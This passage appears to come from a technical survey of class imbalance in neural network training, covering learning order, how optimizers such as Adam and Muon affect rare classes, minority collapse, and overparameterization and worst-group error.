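When the two class centres point in opposite directions, noise in the weights raises the error of both classes equally, so only the offset can make their error rates differ. When the centres are at right angles, the weights are also at fault, which shows when the offsets are fixed at zero. Learning the offsets replaces that fault with a larger one in the offset.

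With two classes, majority noise alone can't push the minority error above 50 percent, so an error well above that suggests a systematic shift toward the majority class. This inference fails with many classes, where noise from several majority classes can push the error close to 100 percent without any shift. Removing the explicit offset from a network's last layer may leave much of the failure in place, because a component shared by all examples can also act as an offset.

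## The order in which classes are learned, and the effect of stopping early

Training would converge to the max-margin classifier if it continued forever, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. A network fits some classes much sooner than others, and class weights can change this order even when they don't affect the limit. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's parameters, can also change the order.

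### The distinctions in a label matrix

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the order in which classes are learned with a model small enough to solve by hand. The model replaces a network's earlier layers with a separate feature vector for each training example, and training adjusts these vectors directly along with the last layer's weights. It leaves out the images, on the assumption that a large enough network could produce any features that lower the training loss. It also uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy to keep the algebra simple.

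The scores then have a fixed target, a table with one row per class and one column per example. Each entry is 1 − 1/c for the correct class and −1/c for the others, where c is the number of classes, so every column adds up to zero. With four classes, a column contains 3/4 for the correct class and −1/4 for each of the others.

The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into a sum of components at right angles to each other. Each component pairs a pattern across classes with a pattern across examples, and its singular value measures its size. For two majority classes with N_maj examples each and two minority classes with N_min each, the components are:

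| Distinction | Pattern across the four classes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Between the majority classes | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | √N_maj |
| Between majority and minority | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | √((N_maj + N_min)/2) |
| Between the minority classes | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | √N_min |

The sizes come from sums of squares. For the distinction between the majority classes, each of the 2N_maj majority examples contributes (1/√2)² = 1/2 and the minority examples contribute nothing, so the sum is N_maj.

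A dataset with only one majority class and one minority class has a single component, so there is no learning order. This matches the earlier set of 505 examples at right angles to one another, whose coefficients all grow equally when training uses no class weights.

### Why small components take longer

Each component of the scores is a product of a weight w in the last layer and a feature strength h. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to h, and h in proportion to w. If the two start equal, their product p follows

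p′ = 2p(σ − p)

where σ is the component's size. While p is small, it grows like exp(2σt). It stays close to zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at σ. If w and h both start at e^(−δ), the rise comes at a time of about δ/σ, so the learning time is inversely proportional to the size of the component.

With an imbalance ratio of R, the network takes √R times as long to separate the minority classes from each other as to separate the majority classes. That is about 3.2 times at a ratio of 10 and 10 times at a ratio of 100.

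The delay arises because training changes the features and the weights together. If the features were fixed, orthogonal and equal in length, all components would cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time.

### Handwritten digits, step by step

Zhao and Thrampoulidis looked for this order in a real network, using the four-class MNIST subset described earlier, with 100 images in two of the classes and 10 in the other two. They trained a three-layer convolutional network with cross-entropy and Adam, and repeatedly checked which labels it gave to each class's training images.

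With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the majority classes apart by step 40. It separated majority from minority by step 150, and the two minority classes from each other at step 183. With class weights inversely proportional to class size, all the distinctions improved together, and progress was balanced by step 70.

The loss on the minority classes rose at first under ordinary training, while the majority loss fell quickly. Minority accuracy on test images began to improve only after about 100 steps of ordinary training, but much sooner with class weights.

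The observed order matches the small model's, but the spacing differs. For a ratio of 10, the model's three learning times are in the proportion 1 : 1.3 : 3.2, while those of the observed steps are 1 : 3.8 : 4.6. Exact agreement would be surprising, since the network was trained on real images with a different loss and optimizer.

### Why weights help early, and when to stop

A class weight ω multiplies the gradient from every example of that class. In the model, this changes the speed at which training separates two classes of N examples each from √N to ω√N. Weights inversely proportional to √N (square-root weights) therefore make the majority–majority and minority–minority speeds equal. Without weights, the longest learning time at an imbalance ratio of 100 is ten times the shortest. Zhao and Thrampoulidis calculate that with square-root weights, the longest is at most 41 percent longer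 than the shortest at any imbalance ratio. Several earlier experimental papers had found square-root weights to be a robust choice.

The more common weights, inversely proportional to N itself, would overcorrect in this model because ω√N would then be largest for the smallest classes. The MNIST experiment used these stronger weights. When the minority digits were 0 and 1 and the majority digits were 2 and 3, the weighted network classified the minority correctly from the start. It learned the minority later when the roles were swapped, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute the difference to 0 and 1 being easier to tell apart. The weights sped up minority learning in every combination of digits they tried.

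Weighted and unweighted training still finish with the same scores, because the target matrix doesn't contain the weights and the model has enough parameters to match it exactly. Cross-entropy has no finite target, but the weights similarly matter more early in training than late. The coefficient log(1 + ωt) at first grows in proportion to the weight ω, but later the weight only adds a constant, log ω.

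Class weights and early stopping therefore work best together. At step 100 of the MNIST experiment, the unweighted network hadn't separated minority from majority, while the weighted one had made balanced progress on all four classes. Stopping early without weights can leave minority classes unlearned, which fits the high training errors that Sagawa and colleagues found for the smallest groups in their early-stopped networks. Training for much longer removes those errors, along with most of the benefit of the weights.

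Because the majority classes are learned first, overall validation accuracy can level off before the network has learned the minority classes, and a rule that stops at the first plateau may stop too soon. Balanced or worst-class accuracy would show that the minority classes are still improving, if the validation set contains enough minority examples. The small model can't show whether stopping early improves accuracy on new data, because its features are specific to individual training examples.

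### Sign-based and spectral updates

With some optimizers, such as Adam, a model learns the classes at more similar speeds, even without class weights. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam divides that gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If Adam doesn't average over earlier steps, only the sign of the gradient remains, and every parameter moves by the same amount. Theorists use this idealized form, called sign descent, to study Adam.

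Muon, a more recent optimizer for weight matrices, equalizes components instead of individual entries. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps, then sets all nonzero singular values of the average to approximately 1. Its idealized form, without the averaging, is spectral descent.

Suppose a two-by-two weight matrix has to learn one pattern that occurs 500 times and another that occurs 5 times, and gradient descent would change it in the direction

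(500, 0)
(0, 5)

Gradient descent moves 100 times as far for the common pattern as for the rare one. Sign descent and spectral descent both replace the values 500 and 5 with 1, so they move equally far for both patterns.

Now rotate the inputs and outputs by 45 degrees, so that each pattern involves all four entries. The direction becomes

(252.5, 247.5)
(247.5, 252.5)

The singular values are still 500 and 5. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only the common pattern. Spectral descent produces rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns in equal amounts. Unlike sign descent, it balances the patterns regardless of the coordinates.

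Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove a more general version for a matrix that stores many facts with orthogonal representations. They consider a single step large enough for the model to recall the best-learned fact with probability close to 1. After a spectral step, the probability of recalling the worst-learned fact is almost as high. After a gradient step on imbalanced data, this probability tends to zero as the number of facts grows. After a sign step, it can be high or close to zero, depending on how the representations line up with the coordinates.

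Under cross-entropy, the delay for rare items can be much longer than √R. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent reduces the loss on a fact of frequency p roughly as 1/(pt), where t is training time. A fact 100 times rarer therefore takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. In the paper's model, every occurrence of a fact has the same fixed representation, so progress on the fact is proportional to its frequency. Under spectral descent, the loss falls exponentially and at nearly the same rate for every fact.

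### Photographs at a ratio of 20 to 1

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed a linear model trained with squared loss on unlimited data from Gaussian classes whose centres are at right angles. Gradient descent at first learns each class at a speed proportional to its frequency, so class shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give initial speeds in the ratio 5:3:2. Under spectral descent, the components for all three classes grow at the same speed until each reaches its final value. Vasudeva et al. prove that, if the smallest class is rare enough and there are enough classes, spectral descent's advantage in minority-class loss grows at least linearly with time until spectral descent has fitted that class. Both methods eventually reach the same solution.

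To test this on neural networks, they kept 5,000 images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 250 in each of the other five, and made a version of CIFAR-100 with the same 20-to-1 imbalance. They trained ResNet-18 on the first dataset and ResNet-50 on the second, both from random weights for 200 passes through the data. The optimizers they compared included Muon, Signum (sign descent with momentum), Adam, and normalized momentum descent, a form of gradient descent in which every step has the same length.

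After one pass through CIFAR-10, or about 13 updates, Muon's accuracy on the minority classes was about 20 percent, while Signum and normalized momentum descent were below 10 percent. The three optimizers had similar accuracy on the majority classes. Muon's lead on the minority classes shrank later in training but did not disappear. On CIFAR-10, the lead was larger at higher imbalance ratios, and the optimizers performed about equally when the classes were balanced. The imbalance ratio mattered less on CIFAR-100.

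The ranking of the optimizers depends on where training starts. When Vasudeva and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Adam did best on the minority classes, followed by Muon and Signum. Weighting the loss can also have a stronger effect than the choice of optimizer. On coloured digits where 99 percent of the training images had a misleading colour, normalized momentum descent with weighted cross-entropy beat unweighted Muon very early in training. Muon with weighted cross-entropy did better still. Unweighted Muon has the advantage of not needing labels for the minority groups.

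### How long the majority dominates training

If nobody has identified the minority group, class weights aren't available at all. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study this case. They split the total loss into an unknown minority part and the remaining majority part, and assume only that the gradient of the minority part is never longer than

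ψ(|θ| + D)

Here |θ| is the length of the parameter vector, D is a constant, and ψ is small if the group is small. As long as the total gradient is longer than this limit, a small step of gradient descent cannot raise the majority loss, whatever the minority group is. Once the gradient is shorter, an update can lower the loss on some possible minority group while raising the majority loss.

The length of this first phase follows from how fast the loss falls. Under gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is at least ψ²D² during the phase. If the loss can fall by at most G in total, the phase therefore lasts no longer than

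G / (ψ²D²)

Under sign descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This gives a limit of

G / (ψDM)

where M is roughly the square root of the number of nonzero entries. Spectral descent has the same limit with the rank of the gradient matrix in place of that number. If ψ is ten times smaller, the limit grows a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for the other two.

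These are upper limits, so they don't prove that sign descent is faster on every problem. Comparing times also assumes similar step sizes, but those Lezane and colleagues found in published work on language models differ by a factor of about 700. The end of the phase is a weak milestone because the group that could then benefit may not be the one that matters.

Lezane and colleagues measured the phase directly in linear regression. For d features, the limits suggest that gradient descent takes longer than sign descent by a factor proportional to √d/ψ. The fitted factor on superconductor data was fairly close, at d^0.65/ψ^0.90. On data about song release years, it was d^0.51/ψ^0.37, so the size of the minority mattered much less than the limits suggest.

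They also trained networks on two datasets with a small minority. In the first, the networks had to separate lodgepole pine from all other forest types, and the hidden minority was aspen, at 1.6 percent of the data. The second was CIFAR-10 with most of the car images removed. SGD is gradient descent on small batches, and AdamW is a common variant of Adam. The figures are average accuracies during training, without momentum.

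| Dataset | Optimizer | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | SGD | 51.4% | 88.3% |
| Forest types | AdamW | 63.9% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% |

The choice of optimizer affected the minority more than the majority. The CIFAR-10 averages mostly reflect speed of learning, because they cover only the first 30 recorded iterations and accuracy on both groups reached 99 percent after the fortieth.

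### Rare words and rare facts

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a few tokens are far more common than the rest. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues proposed that this imbalance is one reason Adam trains language models faster than gradient descent does. To test the idea outside language, they built an image dataset with ten ordinary digit classes of 5,000 images each and 10,240 rare classes of 5 images each. A small barcode in the corner of the image distinguishes the rare classes. About half of the images belong to the ten common classes and half to the rare ones.

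Vasudeva and colleagues repeated that experiment with more optimizers. Gradient descent reduced the loss on the common classes but made almost no progress on the rare ones. Adam, Muon and Shampoo, which like Muon works on whole matrices, reduced both. The rare classes together count as much toward the average loss as the common ones, so the delay can't be explained by a difference in total weight. But each rare class is tiny on its own, and gradient descent has to learn more than ten thousand of them.

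The same pattern appears in text. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tracked the training loss on the rarest 5 percent of tokens for 2,000 steps. The loss on the other tokens fell with every optimizer. On the rare tokens, it rose throughout with SGD, but with AdamW and Muon it rose and then fell. By the end, the Muon model had a lower loss on rare tokens than a fully pretrained GPT-2, but a higher loss on common tokens.

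Adam's results are often close to Muon's. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon learned both frequent and rare tokens faster than Adam or SGD on 500 short children's stories. But on a mixture of 90 percent stories and 10 percent simple additions, Adam and Muon did about equally well on the additions, and both did better than SGD.

Wang and colleagues tested rare facts instead of rare words. They generated biographies of more than 200,000 fictional people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and made a few people appear far more often than the rest. A language model with 160 million parameters then answered questions about them. All the optimizers soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people. SGD did poorly on the rarest people, Adam did better, and Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam.

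In a separate experiment on web text, most of Muon's advantage over Adam came from using it for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for those parts gave 3.586, or 94 percent of the improvement. Using it only for the attention matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to gave 3.893, or 9 percent. Earlier research had found that networks store facts mainly in the feed-forward layers and content matrices. In the biography task, Muon likewise helped with rare people mostly when it trained those parts.

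Balanced learning may not be the only reason for Muon's advantage. In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single steps of the two optimizers in a model with 124 million parameters. The steps were about equally long and pointed downhill about equally well, but the loss curved upward 1.76 times as sharply along Adam's steps, which cancelled more of the reduction in loss. On artificial text, Muon's advantage in curvature grew as the data became more imbalanced, so the two explanations may describe the same effect.

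### The margin each optimizer maximizes

On separable data, these optimizers lead to different linear classifiers in the limit. Each maximizes the smallest score gap relative to the size of the weights, but they differ in how they measure size:

| Optimizer | Measure of the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Sign descent, and Adam on the full dataset | Largest absolute weight |
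| Spectral descent | Largest singular value of the weight matrix |

The limit given for Adam can change when it processes one example at a time. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) prove that Adam then reaches the same classifier as gradient descent on certain datasets, while on others the limit depends on the data. Signum maximizes the margin relative to the largest absolute weight for any batch size, if its momentum is close enough to 1. These results leave out the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent.

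None of the three measures refers to class size, so changing the optimizer doesn't automatically protect small classes in the limit. In the running example, with 5 minority and 500 majority examples and no offsets, the gradients for the two weight vectors are exact opposites, so the gradient matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Spectral descent sets that value to 1, which changes the length of each step but not its direction. If the steps are small, spectral descent follows the same path as gradient descent to the same classifier, which misses about 36 percent of new minority examples.

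With many classes, the choice of optimizer can affect accuracy on new data as well as speed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained linear classifiers with cross-entropy on 100 examples with 200 features and 20 classes, the rarest of which had only one or two examples on average. Spectral descent, stopped early, had higher balanced and worst-class accuracy on new data than sign descent or normalized gradient descent had at any stopping point. Spectral descent was most accurate before it reached its max-margin classifier, so a larger margin did not mean better accuracy on rare classes.

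### Slow fitting and poor generalization

Slow fitting raises the training error, not the generalization gap. It affected both the unweighted MNIST network at step 100 and the GPT-2 model trained with SGD. More training steps, class weights or a different optimizer can fix it.

In the running example, the classifier fits all five minority training examples and the gap remains. A faster optimizer would fit them sooner but would not strengthen the minority signal.

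Muon's early lead on minority photographs in CIFAR-10 could come from faster fitting, better features or both. Only the minority training error at the same step would show how much fitting contributes. The biography task is easier to interpret because a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, so a wrong answer about a rare person mostly means that the model hasn't stored the fact.

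## Networks that learn their own features

The linear theory assumes fixed features, but a neural network also trains the layers that compute them. It could therefore learn better features for a minority class, or features that fit only that class's few training images.

### A model with free features

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) study a model in which training can set each example's feature vector h_i freely. They call it the layer-peeled model, and other authors call it the unconstrained-features model. The learning order in the previous section comes from this model with squared loss, whereas Fang, He and colleagues use cross-entropy.

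Training minimizes the average cross-entropy of the scores w_k · h_i, with no offsets, while limiting the average squared length of the weight vectors and, with each class counting equally, that of the features. These limits stand in for weight decay, the L2 penalty that most networks use. Without them, the loss would keep falling as the vectors grew.

Fang and colleagues present their derivation as heuristic. They assume that when the earlier layers have bounded weights, the features those layers can produce fill an ellipsoid. Because the model doesn't include the images, two similar photographs need not have similar features.

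### Neural collapse on balanced data

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in networks trained on balanced classes until the loss was almost zero. They named it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the angles are as large as possible.
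- Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier picks the class whose mean is closest to the example's features.

For c classes, the largest angle that every pair of class vectors can have at once has a cosine of −1/(c − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Fang and colleagues prove that on balanced data every optimal solution of their model has exactly this arrangement, provided there are at least c − 1 features.

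### How minority classes merge

The symmetry disappears when class sizes are unequal. Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for ten classes, some with N_maj examples each and the rest with N_min. As the imbalance ratio grew, the angles between the minority weight vectors shrank. Beyond a certain ratio, the angles were zero and the vectors had about the same length, so all the minority classes received identical scores. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

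Their theorem is weaker than the numerical result. They proved that, for a fixed number of classes, the difference between any two minority weight vectors tends to zero as the imbalance ratio tends to infinity. They left open whether the vectors become exactly equal at a finite ratio.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold. They replaced the two limits with penalties of strength λ_W on the weights and λ_H on the features, and added penalized offsets. The smallest total penalty on weights and features that produce a given table of scores is then λ times the sum of the table's singular values, where λ = √(λ_W λ_H).

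The threshold follows from comparing a cost with a benefit. Suppose the network gives all minority classes the same score. To begin telling them apart, it has to add a small component of size ε to the table of scores. The penalty rises by λε, and the average loss falls by about

(√N_min / N) ε

where N is the total number of training examples. The factor √N_min is the size of the distinction between minority classes in the label matrix from the previous section. The separation is worthwhile only if

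λ < √N_min / N

A stronger penalty merges the minority classes. If λ also exceeds √N_maj / N, even the majority classes merge. For c_maj majority classes and c_min minority classes, minority collapse occurs once the imbalance ratio reaches

(1 / (λ√N_min) − c_min) / c_maj

With five majority and five minority classes, 100 examples per minority class and λ = 0.005, this ratio is only 3. Some of Hong and Ling's other experiments used penalties equivalent to λ = 0.00003, which would raise the ratio to about 630, so the penalty matters as much as the imbalance.

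Hong and Ling also prove that the symmetric arrangement returns if the class sizes grow at a fixed imbalance ratio and the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The deviation from symmetry shrinks slowly, on the order of 1/log N. As in the linear model, the imbalance ratio alone doesn't determine how badly the minority classes fare.

### Minority collapse in real networks

Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers for 350 passes through CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The angles between minority weight vectors fell to zero in these networks too, and did so at a lower ratio when weight decay was larger. In a ResNet-18 with seven majority classes, the vectors merged at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one image per minority class, and at 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two.

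Hong and Ling tested their threshold on a ResNet-18 with 500 images in each majority class and 100 in each minority class. With five classes of each kind, the minority predictions merged at λ = 0.0033, as the formula predicted. With three majority and seven minority classes, they merged at the predicted value of 0.0045. The formula was less accurate for the merger of all ten classes, which it predicted at 0.0102 but which happened between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

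Hong and Ling obtained this agreement by penalizing the last-layer features directly and switching off ordinary weight decay. The test supports the calculation for a network altered to resemble the model, but it doesn't give the threshold for a network with ordinary weight decay, where λ has no exact counterpart.

Minority collapse also can't explain failures at zero training error, because a network that always gives two minority classes the same score can't tell their training images apart either. It is therefore closer to the classical compromise between classes, except that the compromise comes from the penalty rather than from overlap in the data. Fang and colleagues point out that the training error from minority collapse is very small on average because the minority classes contain so few images.

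### Weak penalties and unequal angles

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model fits every training example, but the arrangement is still not symmetric. In this limit, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues described in 2022, the scores become proportional to the label matrix, so every training example has the same score gap regardless of its class. The singular value decomposition of that matrix gives the weight vectors and features.

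For two majority and two minority classes, the sizes in the previous section's table lead to the following angles:

| Imbalance ratio | Angle between majority weight vectors | Angle between minority weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109° | 109° |
| 10 | 117° | 85° |
| 100 | 118° | 56° |
| 10,000 | 119° | 19° |

The minority vectors move together but never merge at a finite ratio, which confirms that full collapse requires a penalty.

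The same calculation gives the minority classes a wide margin between them, despite the small angle. At a ratio of 100, each minority training example is about 3.2 times as far from the boundary between the two minority classes as a majority example is from the boundary between the two majority classes. Minority feature vectors can be long because there are few of them, so they add little to the total penalty. Minority and majority examples are equally far from the boundaries that separate minority from majority classes. These training distances do not imply that new minority examples will be misclassified.

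### Losses that restore the symmetry

Two papers from 2026 address which losses produce the balanced arrangement on imbalanced data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes is enough. This is the same as weighting each class by its inverse frequency. Once all examples of a class share one feature vector, this loss is the same as if the dataset had one example per class. The result holds for cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction.

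Class weights still matter here, although they drop out of the limit in the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues bound the scores. They fix the length of every weight vector and feature vector at 1 and multiply their inner product by a constant, which is 8 in their main experiments. With ten classes in the symmetric arrangement, no score gap can then exceed about 8.9, so the shift of 4.6 that a class weight of 100 produces never becomes negligible.

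ResNet-18 was trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. With class-averaged cross-entropy, the average cosine between a class mean and another class's weight vector was −0.109, close to the ideal −0.111. With binary cross-entropy and ordinary averaging, the cosines ranged from about −0.3 for the largest classes to about 0.1 for the smallest.

In the symmetric arrangement, every class has the same average loss. Wang and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* that training cannot converge to this arrangement if the class losses stay unequal by more than a fixed relative amount.

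Their method recalculates the class weights for every batch. When its regularization is weak, a class's weight is close to the average loss divided by that class's own loss, so a class with twice the average loss gets about half the usual weight. This equalizes the weighted losses, whereas the theorem concerns the unweighted ones. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in fewer batches. On CIFAR-100-LT, the method came closer to the symmetric arrangement than the other weightings they tested, and its class losses were also the most equal.

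### Training geometry and test accuracy

These results describe where training examples end up, and no general theorem connects that arrangement to error on new examples. In the model with free features, error on new examples is undefined, because the model has no rule for assigning features to a new image. Hong and Ling say that they do not treat generalization and that most work on how it relates to neural collapse is empirical. They cite experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the features of test images did not collapse to their class means.

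Fang and colleagues trained networks on FashionMNIST with six images in each minority class, first with majority classes of the same size and then with majority classes 1,000 times larger. Minority accuracy was worse with the larger majority classes, although the minority images were just as informative. With seven majority classes, ResNet-18 recognised only 5.5 percent of new minority images, fewer than the 10 percent expected from random guessing. Merging weight vectors could contribute to the lower accuracy, but so could a shift toward the majority or noise from majority examples.

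Repeating the minority images shows more clearly that equal angles need not mean the best accuracy. In the model with free features, repeating each minority image 1,000 times cancels the imbalance and makes all the angles equal. Fang and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 repetitions. Some repetition helped in every case, but 1,000 repetitions never gave the best test accuracy. In a VGG network with five majority classes, repetition raised minority accuracy from 20 to 57 percent.

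Inverse-frequency weights, which Li and colleagues call optimal for neural collapse, show a similar discrepancy. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT and obtained these test accuracies:

| Imbalance ratio | Plain cross-entropy | Inverse-frequency weights | Weights from Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 36.8% | 25.3% | 43.1% |

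At ratios of 100 and 200, the network did worse with inverse-frequency weights than with no weights. A weighting that is optimal for the geometry can therefore be a poor choice for an ordinary training run. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes vectors of fixed length and the networks trained for only 200 passes.

Wang and colleagues' method improved both symmetry and accuracy, but that doesn't show that the symmetry caused the gain in accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of the ImageNet photograph collection, accuracy with their weights was still 8.3 percent on the smallest classes, compared with 66.8 percent on the largest.

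### Features that deviate on new examples

Connecting training geometry with test error requires knowing where the features of new examples fall. In their 2020 paper, *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye and colleagues studied feature deviation, the difference between a class's features on training and test images. This deviation is larger for minority classes. A network can map all its training images from a rare class close to the right weight vector but map new images of that class elsewhere, possibly across a decision boundary.

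*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) uses the same comparison to measure generalization. It compares the distributions of training and test features for each class, rather than subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy. The paper describes the gap as particularly large in imbalanced learning. Majority classes should have similar features in training and testing because they have many varied examples.

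Part of this deviation would exist even if the features were fixed. The mean of N random examples typically misses the true class mean by a distance proportional to 1/√N, so the mean of 5 examples is about ten times as far off as the mean of 500. Training the earlier layers adds to the deviation by moving the features of the training images toward their own class's weight vector, using whatever details of those images make this possible. New images don't have the same details, so their features don't move as far.

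The linear theory has a close parallel. In the running example, a minority training example has a much larger score gap than a new one because the weights contain the training example's own noise. In a deep network, that noise can also shape the features. The classifier may then fit minority features that new examples never produce, and correcting the classifier's offsets can't fully fix this.

A measured deviation doesn't show how much comes from sampling and how much from training. Passing the same images through a network that never trained on them would isolate the sampling part, since any further difference between training and test images must come from training. Retraining only the last layer, a correction covered later, tests whether the features can still separate the classes.

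### Whether larger networks are worse for minorities

If networks fail on minority groups because they can fit any training data, larger networks might fail more. Sagawa and colleagues found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, where they varied model size and weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" reports experiments on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. On CelebA, a ResNet-10 was trained at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4 percent of the worst group's training examples and 25.6 percent of its test examples. As width increased, the group's training error fell to zero and its test error rose above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier was trained on up to 10,000 random nonlinear combinations of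 pretrained features. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6 percent, with 90 combinations. In models large enough to fit every training example, it was at least 42.4 percent. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

Three conditions were necessary for this harm:

- The loss had to give extra weight to the minority groups. Under ordinary training, error on the worst group was poor at every size.
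- The groups had to be unequal. In simulations with equal groups, larger models did better on the worst group too.
- The data had to contain a misleading attribute that predicted the label well for the majority. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with pure noise, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error.

However, the groups in the last simulation differed only in the misleading attribute, so removing that attribute left no distinct minority to misclassify. The simulation is therefore not evidence about small classes.

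In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), Maity, Roy and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a regression problem. The features have the same distribution in both groups, but each group's target is a different linear function of them, plus noise. The model has a hidden layer with random, fixed weights and a trained output layer. As the hidden layer grows beyond the size needed to fit the training data, the minority's error falls or stays about the same. Maity and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments by Pham and colleagues (2021), in which larger networks improved worst-group accuracy or did not harm it.

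The two papers make different comparisons:

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Maity and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classification | Regression |
| Training loss | Minority groups weighted up | Unweighted |
| Difference between groups | Misleading attribute, but one rule works for everyone | The rule itself |
| Sizes compared | Below and above a perfect fit | Mainly above a perfect fit |

Differences in the training loss explain much of the disagreement. Reweighting the loss protects the minority class mainly in models too small to fit every example, so a larger model loses much of that protection. Ordinary training never provided this protection, so increasing the model's size does less harm. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also notes that the harm Sagawa and colleagues found concerns the reweighted loss.

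When the groups' rules conflict, a model's error on the minority can fall simply because the model follows the majority rule less closely, without learning anything useful about the minority. Suppose 80 percent of the data belong to the majority and the minority's rule is exactly the opposite. The linear predictor with the lowest average error follows the majority rule at 0.6 times its full strength. Its squared error on the minority, excluding noise, is 2.56 times that of a model that always predicts zero, so shrinking its predictions toward zero would reduce that error.

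Maity and colleagues themselves report two exceptions. In an ordinary linear model with a strong signal, adding parameters made the minority's error worse. They set that model aside because it did not match experiments on deep networks. In a classification version of their random-feature model, adding parameters helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. The result "improves or does not harm" therefore applies to one regression model, not to overparameterized classifiers in general.

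A larger model need not do worse on minority groups, even when the data contain a misleading attribute. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a linear classifier on Gaussian data with such an attribute. They multiply each group's scores by a factor roughly proportional to its size, which forces larger margins on the minority. Their bound on worst-group error then shrinks exponentially as the model grows, at any imbalance ratio. The bound requires the useful features to be at least as strong as the misleading ones, and the total signal to grow faster than the square root of the number of features. They also prove that adding constants to the scores can leave a worst-group error that does not vanish. In their model, the error depends on which perfect fit training selects, as well as on the number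 of parameters.

### When memorizing rare examples helps

Researchers, including Sagawa and colleagues, often attribute minority error to memorization. According to *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, a network's tendency to memorize limits its generalization on minority classes. However, Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that accurate learning on long-tailed data can depend on memorization.

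He starts by observing that a class usually contains many subtypes, some of which appear only once in the training set. A learner can't distinguish the only example of a real subtype from a mistake that will never recur. If the subtype is real, not fitting the example leads to more errors on new data.

Suppose a population contains 1,000 rare subtypes, each one ten-thousandth of the total, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 subtypes will appear exactly once. If a classifier ignores those examples and can't infer their labels from anything else, it will misclassify new examples of the same subtypes, which make up 3.7 percent of the population. Fitting a single mislabeled example adds much less error, provided it affects only the predictions for examples that closely resemble it.

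This benefit cannot occur in Mor and Carmon's model, which assumes that the noise in a new example is independent of the noise in every training example. Suppose instead that, in the running example, the noise of a new minority example has an inner product of 0.1 with the noise of one minority training example. Without offsets, this adds about 0.1 to the average score gap of 0.016, and the error falls from 36 percent to less than 1 percent. With learned offsets, the average gap rises only from −0.92 to −0.73, and the classifier still gets nearly every such example wrong. Memorized details can therefore help a minority class, but a large offset can cancel the benefit.

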